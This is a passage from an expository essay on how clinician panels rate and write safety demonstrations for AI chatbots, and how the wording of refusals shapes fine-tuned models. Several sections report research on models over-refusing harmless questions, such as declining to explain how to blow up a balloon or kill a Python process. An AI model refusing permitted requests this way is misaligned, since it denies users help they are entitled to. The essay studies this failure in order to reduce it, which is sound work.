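A much larger set of ratings suggests that physicians' fixed habits explain little of their disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a model's answer met a stated criterion. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Which physician gave the verdict accounted for 2.4% of the variation, and which criterion they were judging accounted for 15.8%. Discarding the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered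 the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

This suggests that replacing a company's harshest raters would do little to reduce disagreement. Clinical outlooks could still play a part. A doctor who is strict about suicide and relaxed about diet has no overall leaning, so the resulting disagreements with other raters would fall into the unexplained 81.8%.

Missing information made more difference. Physicians had 2.55 times the odds of disagreeing when the conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording, which would raise a 20% chance of disagreement to about 39%. Real uncertainty in medicine had no effect. One of Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists explained that raters have to picture the person who will receive the answer, and "I might imagine a different person than you do." A company that writes its own training prompts can add the missing details, or have its experts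 agree on what the model should ask. However, missing or ambiguous information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

### What 74% agreement is worth

OpenAI's clinicians, who rated answers for the ChatGPT update of October 2025, look much more united. OpenAI reports that they reached the same conclusion about whether a response was desirable 71–77% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by luck, however. Cohen's kappa removes it:

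$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the agreement observed and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose each clinician approves 70% of answers. Two clinicians who paid no attention to the text would both approve 49% of the time and both disapprove 9% of the time, so they would agree on 58% of answers. Observed agreement of 74%, the middle of OpenAI's range, then gives

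$$\kappa = \frac{0.74 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} = 0.38$$

which means that the clinicians achieved 38% of the possible improvement on chance. The 70% is an assumption, since OpenAI doesn't publish the approval rate. At an approval rate of 50%, kappa would be 0.48, and at 80% it would be 0.19. OpenAI itself describes the reliability as fair.

The 0.38 for OpenAI's clinicians and 0.295 for the psychiatrists don't show which group agreed more. Kappa here measures agreement on a yes-or-no verdict and depends on how often raters say yes. The intraclass correlation measures agreement on scores from 1 to 5, counts large gaps more heavily than small ones, and depends on how much the answers differ. OpenAI's clinicians also judged different answers, from models of different quality, and gave an overall verdict instead of eight separate scores. A fair comparison would need both groups to rate the same answers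 on the same scale.

### Narrower questions get more agreement

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) got far better agreement on psychosis, one of the subjects that had most divided the three psychiatrists. They consulted three clinical psychologists and two psychiatrists and drew up seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response validates the user's delusion and whether it fails to suggest professional help. They tried the questions on practice cases and rewrote the ones that caused disagreement. Two raters then applied them to 64 responses from four models, making 448 judgements each, and reached a kappa of 0.80.

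Neither rater had clinical training, so the result shows that two laypeople can apply clinicians' rules consistently, not that clinicians agree about psychosis. This may be more useful to a company, because experts can spend their time writing the questions.

Disagreement among experts may have moved from rating responses to writing the criteria. Reese and colleagues' criteria penalize a response for challenging a delusion, giving advice other than a referral, or encouraging the user to keep talking. After working with clinicians, OpenAI published a model reply to someone who believes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. This reply would fail all three criteria, because it tells the user that "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts", lists steps for calming down, and asks what feels most frightening. Raters could agree almost perfectly with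 others using the same set of rules, yet the two sets could produce models that behave in opposite ways.

Licensed clinicians can also agree when they have a detailed checklist, even about suicide. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had six clinicians score 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety, with three clinicians scoring each conversation. The form had 30 items, many concrete, such as whether the chatbot gave a working crisis line. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77. Pairs of clinicians gave the same rating 83% of the time. With four possible ratings, chance alone would have produced agreement only about 28% of the time, so the result is a bigger improvement on OpenAI's 71–77% than it looks.

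These clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and got feedback after every 30 conversations. When they did disagree, most often one gave the best rating and another gave the worst, because a single serious failing was enough to earn a conversation the worst rating. A checklist can produce consistent scores overall and still leave a few extreme disagreements about individual answers.

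Clinicians seem to agree more about whether someone is in danger than about what to say next. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026), five licensed psychologists judged simulated conversations. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.79 on whether a conversation showed a risk of harm, 0.43 on whether the model had responded with the right urgency, and 0.30 on whether it had kept its rapport with the user. The last two figures come from only 74 conversations, all of them risky, and this narrower range of cases may have lowered them. Still, the same people made all three judgements, and they agreed least about the qualities a writer has most control over.

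### Settling on one answer

Suppose nine clinicians must settle on a reply to a message that expresses hopelessness but doesn't mention suicide. Six want the reply to offer sympathy and advise the person to see a doctor. The other three want it to also ask directly whether the person is thinking of suicide. The model's behaviour will depend partly on how the panel decides.

In a majority vote, each clinician judges independently, and the option with the most support goes into the data. The question about suicide loses six to three, so it is left out, and the finished demonstration doesn't show that three clinicians wanted it. Yet under Bentley and colleagues' rubric, failing to ask about suicide when there are signs of risk counts as a high potential for harm, so a different panel might have required the question.

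Bentley and colleagues set their reference ratings by majority vote among three clinicians, one of them a psychologist. Of 450 ratings, 336 were unanimous and 113 were split two to one. In the one remaining case, all three clinicians differed, and the psychologist's rating was used. The psychologist was outvoted in only seven of the 113 splits, compared with about 38 expected by chance. On this task, the psychologist alone would have given nearly the same results as the panel.

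Voting on a written answer one part at a time can produce a reply that nobody wants. Three experts might each think a good reply has room for only two of three elements: a crisis line, a direct question and a disclaimer. The first wants the line and the question, the second the question and the disclaimer, and the third the line and the disclaimer. Every element wins by two votes to one, so the finished reply contains all three, and every expert thinks it's too long. A panel can avoid this by voting on complete drafts.

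The number of experts who must agree also affects the result. Areias and colleagues treated a conversation as risky if even one psychologist flagged it. By that standard, 84% of their system's alarms about harm to others were correct. When they switched to a majority vote, the figure fell to 55%, although the system hadn't changed. Training a model on labels that follow the most worried expert would presumably make it more cautious, with fewer missed dangers and more over-refusal, but the study didn't test this.

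In **adjudication**, two people label each item independently. If they differ, they talk it over, a third person decides, or one defers to the other under a rule agreed in advance. In the example, a senior clinician would read both drafts and choose. The minority view can win this way, but only if the adjudicator shares it, and the adjudicator's views then determine the outcome of every disputed case.

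In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) used a deference rule when they built a filter for mental-health chatbots. Two clinicians, both doctoral trainees in clinical psychology, labelled 94 messages. They agreed on 41, used the rule to settle 52, and discussed the last one in a meeting, and the researchers reported both labels for it. More than half of the reference set depended on the rule. When the researchers repeated their analysis with the other clinician's labels, no conclusion changed direction, though one figure moved by 9.8 percentage points. Any project that adjudicates disagreements could run the same check with little extra work.

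Lyu and colleagues also show what can happen when doubtful cases default to caution. Their filter assumes the worst about any fact it can't determine. They tested it on replies to 500 borderline health prompts that most safety classifiers had judged harmless. After they revised the rules and reworded the instructions for extracting facts, the share of replies it blocked rose from 6% to 16%. The clinicians' rule changes accounted for a net six of the 50 extra blocks, and the new wording for the rest. The clinicians chose to keep the cautious default after the researchers showed them its downside. These figures come from a filter that checks a finished model's replies, so they aren't direct evidence about demonstrations.

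Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication can help with disagreements like the ones they found, though they didn't try it. They argue that it would force an expert to abandon a defensible philosophy, and that longer discussion may measure conformity instead of judgement. Their objection is strongest if the aim is to discover the correct reply. But a developer may only need a reply that a reasonable clinician could defend and a record of why the panel chose it, and adjudication can supply both.

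The **Delphi method** replaces the meeting with several rounds of questions. *Developing Language and Image Use Guidance for Communicating About Suicide* describes how panellists see feedback from the group after each round, then confirm or revise their positions. They usually answer anonymously, so a senior professor can't silence the others, and the organisers decide beforehand how much agreement counts as consensus.

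In the example, the three clinicians who want the question could explain their reasons and win over two colleagues by the second round. Five of the nine would then be in favour, but the question would still be left out if the organisers had required 80% agreement. The method gives a minority a fair chance to persuade the others. It also tends to remove whatever stays controversial, which could leave a model with bland replies to the messages that most need a decision.

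The Australian researchers used Delphi to write guidance on how to communicate about suicide, and treated people with experience of it as equals to professionals. Published Delphi studies of chatbots' answers are hard to find. Such a study could help settle how generative models should identify a crisis, since *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that no consensus standards exist for this.

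**Keeping several answers.** Jafari and colleagues propose that experts declare their clinical framework before they start, and that each rating stay labelled with it. A company could label demonstrations the same way and keep both drafts of the reply to the hopeless message, which would preserve the minority view in the data. But if the company trains on all nine clinicians' drafts without the labels, the model will tend to ask about suicide roughly a third of the time, and chance will determine whether a particular person gets the question.

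To avoid this, the prompt has to specify which approach the model should take. A crisis service could do that, because it knows who its users are. Jafari and colleagues concede that this doesn't work for a general-purpose assistant, which can't tell whether the next user is idly curious or in danger. Somebody would still have to choose the default. The labels would at least make that choice visible, and the researchers suggest treating strong disagreement as a signal to behave more cautiously or bring in a person. They didn't train a model on labelled ratings, so the benefit is untested.

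### Trained raters and a wider public

However a panel votes, the result depends on who is on it. Experts and raters trained in a safety policy may all overlook something that other users would notice. The best evidence for this comes from a study of images, *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), which recruited 637 people, balanced across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, to rate 1,000 AI-generated images. Five raters trained in a safety policy had already judged each image, and by majority vote they considered 24% of the images unsafe. They passed many images that the diverse group found harmful, especially those involving bias, but did better on violent and sexual ones.

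This probably overstates the trained raters' blind spots in general. The researchers deliberately favoured images that divided the trained raters. They also took the higher of two scores from each member of the public, one for harm to themselves and one for harm to others, which makes a finding of harm more likely. They had no demographic information about the trained raters, so they couldn't separate the effect of the policy from the effect of the raters' backgrounds. If the policy is right, some of the "missed" harms are cases where the public was too cautious, and a model trained on the public's labels would refuse more than it should.

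Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, analysed 5,372 comments from the diverse raters, which show how this can happen. For one image, made from the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping", 28 people gave violence as a reason for harm and four said the image was not harmful. Several remarked that viewers who hadn't read the prompt would take the paint for blood. A trained rater could correctly say the image shows paint, while the public was thinking about who might see it. Other comments cited fear, disgust or poor image quality, none of which the safety categories covered.

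The differences between demographic groups were mostly modest. The probability that a randomly chosen woman gave a higher score for personal harm than a randomly chosen man was 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The largest difference between ethnic groups was between Black and White raters, at 0.57. Small average differences can still matter for particular items. Of the 450 bias images, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters would each, as a group, probably have flagged 24 to 28 that everyone else would have passed.

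For chatbots, it's less clear that companies should recruit for demographic variety. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) examined safety ratings of chatbot conversations, with 123 ratings for each item. Agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.24, but raters' demographics predicted their ratings only weakly. Jafari and colleagues cite the same dataset as evidence that demographics do predict disagreement, so this isn't settled. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that a person's moral values, or their own past pattern of ratings, predicted safety labels better than demographics did. A company that wants varied opinions on its example answers might therefore do better to ask candidates what they think of a few contested replies than to ask their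 age. But collecting that information is expensive and hard to do at scale, so researchers often use demographics instead.

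## Which parts of a written answer the model learns from

Even when a panel agrees on an excellent answer, the model may learn the wrong thing from it. Fine-tuning gives the words of a stock apology the same weight as the words of a sentence that a clinician spent ten minutes on, and the apology also appears in hundreds of other demonstrations.

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tested MPT-7B-Chat, a public chatbot whose training data included Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations. The chatbot often responded to dangerous requests by saying "I'm not sure what you're asking" or asking the user to rephrase, and both responses are common in those conversations. It had learned a way of not answering, but there was no sign that it had learned why it shouldn't answer.

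### A few hundred examples, and then too many

Bianchi and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how many safety demonstrations a model needs. They took 2,000 hostile questions that hired workers had put to an Anthropic model and used GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, to turn each one into an instruction and write a safe answer, usually a refusal. After reviewing the answers by hand, they fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, on mixtures of 20,000 ordinary examples and between 100 and 2,000 safety examples.

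With no safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding even 100 examples helped, and 500 to 1,000 (about 2% to 5% of the mixture) made the model much less harmful without lowering its scores on general tests. With 2,000, it was too cautious with more than half of 50 harmless questions that sounded alarming, such as where to shoot a photo. The researchers suspected that the training data had too few such questions.

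When the researchers trained the model on the original questions ("How do I break into a house?") instead of the instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"), it obeyed malicious instructions more often. It had apparently learned to refuse requests based on their phrasing as well as their content.

One model wrote all the safety answers and often used the same few openings, so adding examples also repeated those openings more. The experiment therefore couldn't separate the effect of more refusals from the effect of repeated openings.

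### Taking a refusal apart

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, reused the same dataset and varied the text of the answers. Of its 2,163 answers, 1,922 have both a refusal statement, in which the assistant tells the user it won't help, and a rationale, in which it explains what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim had a language model rewrite 256 of the answers into three versions each, one with both parts, one with only the statement and one with only the rationale.

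The table shows the three versions for a bullied pupil who asks for the best way to get revenge. The example comes from a companion test in which the researchers put demonstrations into the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them.

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Statement and rationale | "I'm really sorry to hear that, but I can't assist with revenge." The answer then explains that revenge could make things worse, and suggests talking to a teacher, counsellor or relative. |
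| Statement only | A one-line apology saying that the assistant can't help with "inappropriate or illegal activities". |
| Rationale only | The same explanation and advice, without the first sentence. |

All the help is in the rationale, and the statement alone treats a bullied child as a suspect. But the rationale-only version also loses "I'm really sorry to hear that", which was sympathy rather than part of the refusal. Kim and Kim told the model that rewrote the fine-tuning data to remove every apologetic or polite phrase, so that data probably lost some sympathy too.

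They combined each version with 1,024 ordinary examples and fine-tuned four base models, which had only been pretrained. They tested the resulting models on two sets of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones and two sets of harmful requests. The table gives the pooled results for the harmless questions and the results for the harmful set on which rationale-only training did worse.

| Base model | Harmless, answered: both parts | Harmless, answered: statement only | Harmless, answered: rationale only | Harmful, answered: both parts | Harmful, answered: rationale only |
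|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 46% | 65% | 2% | 6% |
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 55% | 76% | 0% | 6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48% | 54% | 68% | 3% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% | 42% | 71% | 2% | 3% |

When the statement was removed from the full answers, the share of harmless questions that the models answered rose by 20 to 25 percentage points. Asked how to blow up a balloon, the Llama model trained on full answers apologised and refused, while the one trained on rationales gave instructions. Asked how to blow up a house, the model trained on rationales replied that this is illegal and dangerous, without formally declining.

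The loss in safety was small. When a different grader, GPT-5.1, judged the same test, the two kinds of training never differed by more than three points on harmful requests, and neither was consistently safer. On four harder test sets, which include prompts designed to trick a model, the rationale-only models did very slightly better on average.

Kim and Kim cut each rationale to its first sentence, which made it about as long as a refusal statement, and the Llama model then answered 69% of the harmless questions. One sentence of explanation worked about as well as a paragraph, so length doesn't explain the gap.

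The definition of a refusal may explain part of it, though. The grader counted an answer as a refusal if it included any disclaimer or ethical caution, even if the answer went on to give everything the user wanted. For example, a reply that apologises for having no physical abilities and then gives tips on shooting a goal in football counts as a refusal. Models that have learned to open with an apology will do badly under this rule. Kim and Kim checked the grader against human raters and found close agreement (a kappa of 0.81), but they used only answers from a model trained on rationales, which would be much less likely to apologise. The safe completion about paracetamol might also count as a refusal because it warns about other remedies.

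All of these models were also unusually cautious. By comparison, Meta's own assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 83% of the harmless questions and only 4–7% of the harmful requests. A company's full training process evidently fixes much of what goes wrong when a model is trained on 256 demonstrations, so the wording of refusals may matter less in a finished product than in this experiment.

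### Why a repeated opening spreads to harmless questions

A model writes from left to right, so when every refusal starts with an apology, it has to decide whether to refuse before it writes anything about the request. Moving the apology to the end of the demonstrations raised the share of harmless questions that the Llama model answered from 40% to 56%.

Kim and Kim measured how predictable the first word of each model's answer was, using entropy, which is zero when only one word is possible. On harmful requests, the Llama model trained on full answers had an entropy of 0.04, so its first word was almost fixed. The one trained on rationales had an entropy of 1.11, about the same as a choice between three equally likely words. The researchers also blanked out one word of a question at a time to see which words affected the entropy most. They inspected the results for 79 harmless questions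 by hand. The model trained on full answers relied mainly on a risky-sounding word in 61% of cases and on a meaningless one in 30%, while the model trained on rationales relied on informative words in 99%.

In another experiment, Kim and Kim tried to create such an association deliberately. They chose five words (drug, kill, money, steal and shoot) and trained models on rationales, adding the refusal statement only when the request contained one particular word. The Llama model trained with the statement for "steal" answered 52% of harmless questions containing that word, compared with 64% for the model trained without the statement. With "shoot", the share fell from 88% to 72%. The effect wasn't entirely confined to the chosen word, as the share of questions about money that were answered fell from 60% to 42% even when the statement had accompanied one of the other four words. Each figure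 comes from only 50 questions, so a difference of six points is three answers.

An opening phrase can lead a model to turn away harmless questions even if the phrase itself isn't a refusal. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale, the Llama model answered only 45% of the harmless questions. Asked how to fix a cracked pipe, it thanked the user and then advised calling a plumber. In the training examples, the phrase appeared only with dangerous requests, so once the model started an answer with it, a warning was the most likely continuation.

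A team of writers who each word refusals in their own way may lead a model to refuse fewer harmless questions than a repeated template would, but this variety is at best a partial remedy. Kim and Kim tested 15 different refusal statements, from formal to empathetic. The Llama model's share of harmless questions answered rose from 40% to 55%, compared with 65% with no statement. Gemma didn't improve, and Mistral began to answer 9–10% of harmful requests.

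*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how refusals could spread to questions that are never refused in the training data. The researchers calculated the gradient for each training example, which determines how a training step changes the model's weights. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients from harmful requests were very similar, so their effects add up, while those from ordinary requests were scattered. The researchers attribute the similarity to how repetitive refusals are.

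Take a harmless question $i$ that sounds dangerous. Let $m_i$ be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of the correct answer, so that a higher value means a stronger leaning towards refusal. Let $g_i'$ be the gradient for teaching the model to refuse this question, $g_i$ the gradient for teaching it to answer, and $\bar{g}$ the combined gradient from the harmful examples. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the harmful examples changes the leaning by about

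$$\Delta m_i \approx \eta\,\langle g_i' - g_i,\; \bar{g}\rangle$$

where the angle brackets measure how far two gradients point the same way. The change is positive if learning to refuse the harmful requests has more in common with refusing question $i$ than with answering it, and the researchers' measurements suggest that it does. A model can therefore drift towards refusing to explain how to kill a Python process even if every label in its training data is correct. Chen and colleagues didn't vary the wording of the refusals, so the thank-you experiment is better evidence that repetition is to blame.

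### More examples, or different ones

The harm from using too many safety examples seems to depend partly on which part of the answer the model learns from. Kim and Kim repeated their training with up to 2,048 safety examples. The share of harmless questions that the Llama model answered fell from 46% to 18% when it was trained on statements alone. With both parts, the share fell from 40% to 34%, and with rationales alone it barely changed (65% to 66%). Stock refusals seem to cause most of the damage in that model. But the other three models also became more cautious with more rationales. Qwen's share, for example, fell from 71% to 56%, so a developer can still use too many examples of requests to decline.

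The alternative is to add demonstrations for harmless questions that sound dangerous, as Bianchi and colleagues' diagnosis implies. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on 500 examples, 100 of which paired such borderline questions with helpful answers from GPT-4o. The share of the hardest *OR-Bench* questions that the models answered rose from 26% to 66% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 20% to 59% for the 13B version, but fell from 62% to 58% for Gemma-7B. The researchers' own training method raised the three figures to 77%, 73% and 70%. For each borderline example, it removes the part of the gradient that points in the direction the refusals share. It also pushes apart the model's internal representations of harmful and borderline requests. An engineer can therefore reduce over-refusal without having anyone rewrite an answer.

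In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a much larger set, with 15,000 training prompts that look harmful but aren't. Models wrote the answers, following a four-part plan. They first acknowledged that the question had a safe reading and a risky one, then answered the safe reading in full. Next they explained the concern about the risky reading and invited the user to clarify or consult a professional. They closed with a short summary and a reminder to take care.

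In one example, a user asks which secret ingredients food companies use to make children dependent on chocolate spread. The model lists the usual ingredients and explains why sugar and fat together are so appealing. It calls the suggestion of deliberate manipulation a serious allegation, and recommends reading labels or talking to a dietitian. It doesn't mention marketing to children, which a food policy specialist would probably have raised. A second answer, from a model that reasons at length before answering, covers packaging, cartoon characters and advertising.

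Zhang and colleagues mixed 1,300 such demonstrations with 12,000 general ones. Compared with training on the general data alone, this raised Llama-3-8B's share of acceptable answers from 57% to 99% on their own test of harmless questions, and from 45% to 65% on the hard *OR-Bench* questions, which they did not create. Scores on four sets of harmful requests stayed the same or improved slightly.

The smaller gain on *OR-Bench* better indicates how the model would handle unfamiliar questions. The researchers didn't train a model on plain, helpful answers to the same questions, so even that gain may come more from the prompts than from the four-part plan. Their scoring is also generous. It counts an answer that covers the safe part and withholds the rest as a success for both harmful and harmless requests, so a model that always answered this way would score 100% on both. Kim and Kim's grader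 would call many of these answers refusals, so developers can't compare the two results until somebody scores both sets of answers by the same rule.

The four-part plan is also a template, and several of the published answers open by noting that the question raises more than one issue. Given Kim and Kim's experiment with thanks, it would be worth checking whether the model has learned to associate that opening with particular behavior.

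### What a specialist's reasons might add

A refusal like "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" can't teach a model anything a toxicologist knows, even if a toxicologist wrote it, because anyone could have written the same words. This may help explain why Mu and colleagues got nearly equal scores from models fine-tuned on human and synthetic answers.

A rationale can include what its writer knows about the subject. Suppose a user asks how much cough syrup it takes to get high. A contractor might write that misusing medicine is dangerous. A pharmacist could add that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol, which can damage the liver before a person feels ill. That warning is useful to someone who was going to try it anyway, and it gives the model a reason specific to this request rather than one that would fit many others.

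Kim and Kim compared rationales that name the requested action with rationales that refer only to "this kind of behavior". Naming the action raised the share of harmless questions answered by 9 to 15 percentage points across the four models. The researchers' instructions forbade adding any other information, so the better rationales differed only in using words such as "counterfeiting money", which anyone can write. A single sentence also worked about as well as a full paragraph, so the experiment gives little reason to commission long expert explanations if the only goal is to reduce over-refusal. Experts may do more to improve the accuracy of the model's answers, which the researchers didn't score.

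Specific reasons also carry risks. The models trained on them answered harmful requests slightly more often (8% versus 3% for Mistral on one set). An expert's explanation of a danger, like the toxicologist's answer about paracetamol, may also reveal the detail that the policy is meant to withhold.

The evidence is even thinner for people in distress. In OpenAI's rule-based study, the example reply to a suicidal user ended by saying that the assistant couldn't help. A clinician would have good reason to cut that sentence, and these results suggest that cutting it might also make the model less likely to refuse other people. The sympathy at the start should stay, even though it begins with the same "I'm sorry" that Kim and Kim removed. The harmless questions in Kim and Kim's tests were mostly like "shoot a photo", so nobody knows how cutting the refusal or the sympathy would affect a conversation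 with a frightened or despairing person.

All four studies changed the text, the number of examples or the training method. None compared answers by different authors, and models wrote almost all the answers. No specialist wrote any, so the idea that specialists' reasons would make a better model is an inference from these experiments.

### An experiment that would vary the writer

A direct test would give the same prompts to different writers and keep everything else fixed. Researchers could collect about 500 requests on a fact-heavy subject such as medication. One third might call for a refusal, one third for a partial answer and one third for full help. The set would include some harmless requests that closely resemble the dangerous ones. Screened contractors, pharmacists and a language model would each answer every request under the same written policy. Kim and Kim's results changed markedly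 with only 256 safety examples, so a set of this size should be enough to show an effect if the writers' answers differ in ways the model can learn.

Each human group would need at least ten writers, or one gifted contractor could decide the result. Splitting each group in half and training a separate model on each half's answers would show how much difference the individuals make. If the models from the two halves of the pharmacists differ from each other as much as they differ from the contractors' models, the writers' profession doesn't explain the difference.

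The researchers would fine-tune the same base model on each set, with the same general data and settings, and repeat every run with several random seeds. They should do this once with the answers as written and once after an editor has given them all the same length and style of opening. If an advantage disappears after the editing, it came from habits of style, which a contractor could learn from a guide. Otherwise, it came from the content. A pharmacist would have to check that the editor hadn't corrected the contractors' mistakes or removed the experts' warnings.

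A third version would replace every refusal with the same stock sentence. If the model learns what specialists know from the reasons they give for refusing, the specialists' advantage on requests that call for a refusal should shrink in this version.

Graders who don't know which model wrote an answer should record harmful content, needless refusals, partial answers and factual errors separately, because a single score could hide an improvement in one that came with a decline in another. The test prompts should include real conversations as well as trick questions. The researchers would need about 430 harmless test prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in needless refusals from 10% to 5%, at the usual 5% significance level. They would need fewer if they compared the models prompt by prompt. They should test the models after fine-tuning and again after identical reinforcement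 learning, which can erase the wording of a demonstration and might also erase the pharmacists' advantage.

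## Models that draft, people who edit or set the rules

The pharmacists, contractors and model in that experiment would each write alone. In practice, developers often use a hybrid protocol, which divides the work between people and models. An expert may edit a model's draft, or people may write only the rules and leave every answer to the model. The most detailed trial of editing took place in an eye hospital, where researchers measured the answers but didn't train a model on them. The studies of written rules did train models, but none trained a second model on answers that people had written to the same rules, so they can't show how replacing the human writer affected the trained model.

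### Nine ophthalmologists and a drafting model

Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, asked nine ophthalmologists at an Indian hospital group to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. The doctors wrote some answers from scratch. For others, they started from a draft by GPT-4o and either edited the text themselves or typed instructions for the model to carry out. Three doctors answered each question, each using a different method. Two of their colleagues then rated every answer for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of harm, without knowing which method was used.

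Both assisted methods beat writing from scratch on all three measures. Instructing the model also came out slightly safer than editing by hand.

| | Writing | Editing the draft | Instructing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| Average time per answer | 52 s | 28 s | 46 s |
| Average time when the doctor changed the draft | – | 50 s | 85 s |
| Drafts the doctor changed | – | 23.6% | 35.4% |
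| Average length in characters | 90 | 335 | 352 |

The doctors' own answers were very short, which probably explains much of the gap. When asked whether to take blood pressure medicine on the day of surgery, one doctor wrote only that the patient should follow their doctor's instructions carefully. The participants were unpaid surgeons replying as they might between operations, and some did part of the work on their phones. People paid to write example answers would presumably write longer ones.

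The study also has no ratings of untouched drafts. Doctors left 110 of the 144 drafts in the editing condition unchanged, so most of the answers in that condition were written entirely by GPT-4o. The results show that doctors with a draft do better than hurried doctors without one, but not how much the doctors added.

Some of the changes clearly mattered. For the question "Do they put a needle in your eye during cataract surgery?", the draft began with "No". One doctor, editing by hand, changed this to say that some steps do use needles. A second doctor, instructing the model, told it to remove the first sentence, which would take out the false statement without supplying the true one. That may be enough for a patient reading the answer, but a model trained on it as an example would learn to avoid the question.

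Another doctor caught advice to fast for six hours before the operation. Six hours is right for a general anaesthetic, but surgeons usually do this operation under a local one, which requires only two. Doctors also replaced dollars with rupees and changed the name of a surgical technique to the one common in India, because the researchers hadn't told GPT-4o where the patients lived. The doctors made more deletions (63) than additions (43) or corrections (27), and they almost always removed closing lines such as "consult your doctor".

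The doctors also left in some advice they wouldn't have written. One draft said patients could wash their hair after a week, though the doctor checking it normally says two weeks. He left it because it was "not completely wrong". Another participant worried that the drafts "can manipulate our thinking". Judging by the average times, doctors spent about 21 seconds on each draft they left unchanged, which is long enough to read 60 words but not to look anything up.

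All of the questions were routine. None called for a refusal, and none came from someone in crisis or who might misuse the answer. Telling someone the wrong date for washing their hair is also a much smaller problem than telling them the wrong dose.

### When the draft is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion against one's own judgement. Researchers can measure it by planting errors and counting how many get through. Biro and colleagues did this in 2025 with 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that each doctor handled 18 patient messages with AI drafts, four of which contained errors. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unchanged, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to fix the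 errors adequately. Three-quarters of the doctors thought the drafts were safe.

If a share $e$ of drafts contain a serious error and a reviewer fixes a share $c$ of those, then $e(1-c)$ of the approved answers are still wrong. These doctors fixed between 25% and 35% of the errors. At that rate, a review would cut 50 faulty answers per thousand to between 33 and 38. A second reviewer would help less than the formula suggests, because a second doctor will probably miss many of the same plausible mistakes as the first.

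Expertise reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The experts were more than twice as likely as the beginners to resist a bad suggestion, which is a good reason to hire them as editors, but they still rated more than half of those mammograms incorrectly.

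Teaching people about AI doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan, doctors could choose whether to consult ChatGPT about invented cases. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course on AI, NEJM Clinician reports. Those whose ChatGPT advice contained deliberate errors still scored significantly lower than those who got sound advice.

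*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested the same effect outside medicine, on people who label data. It showed 410 crowdworkers a model's suggested labels for subjective questions. The suggestions didn't make the workers faster, but they did make them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. Models then scored much better against these labels than against labels from people who had worked unaided. If a company has experts approve a model's drafts and then tests the model against the approved answers, it could therefore overestimate the model's quality, because the drafts may have influenced the experts.

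One remedy is to have people make their own judgement before they see the model's output. Annotators did this in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled text in several languages. An expert editing a demonstration could similarly note the two or three points that a good answer needs before opening the draft. The ophthalmologist would have written "two weeks" and then noticed that the draft had "one week". This step would reduce the time saved by drafting, which is already uncertain. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a study of 10,679 real replies in which doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long to reply as before, and sent longer messages.

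The order can also be reversed, so that the expert writes and the model edits. In *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite physicians' answers to make them clearer and kinder. Patients preferred the rewrites, which stayed close to the originals in meaning, with a similarity of up to 0.93 on a scale where 1 is identical. That score has limited value because the model started from the physician's text and because, as Barone and colleagues acknowledge, the score can miss a wrong dose. Part of their expert assessment was also simulated.

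Still, this arrangement suits clinicians who know what matters but write tersely. If a pharmacist writes three blunt sentences about paracetamol and a model turns them into a readable answer, the pharmacist has chosen the facts without relying on a draft. The pharmacist would then have to check that the model hadn't added anything.

### From written principles to answers

Editing keeps an expert involved in every answer. Alternatively, people can write down how the model should behave and let a model produce all the demonstrations. Anthropic tried an early version of this approach in 2022 with Constitutional AI.

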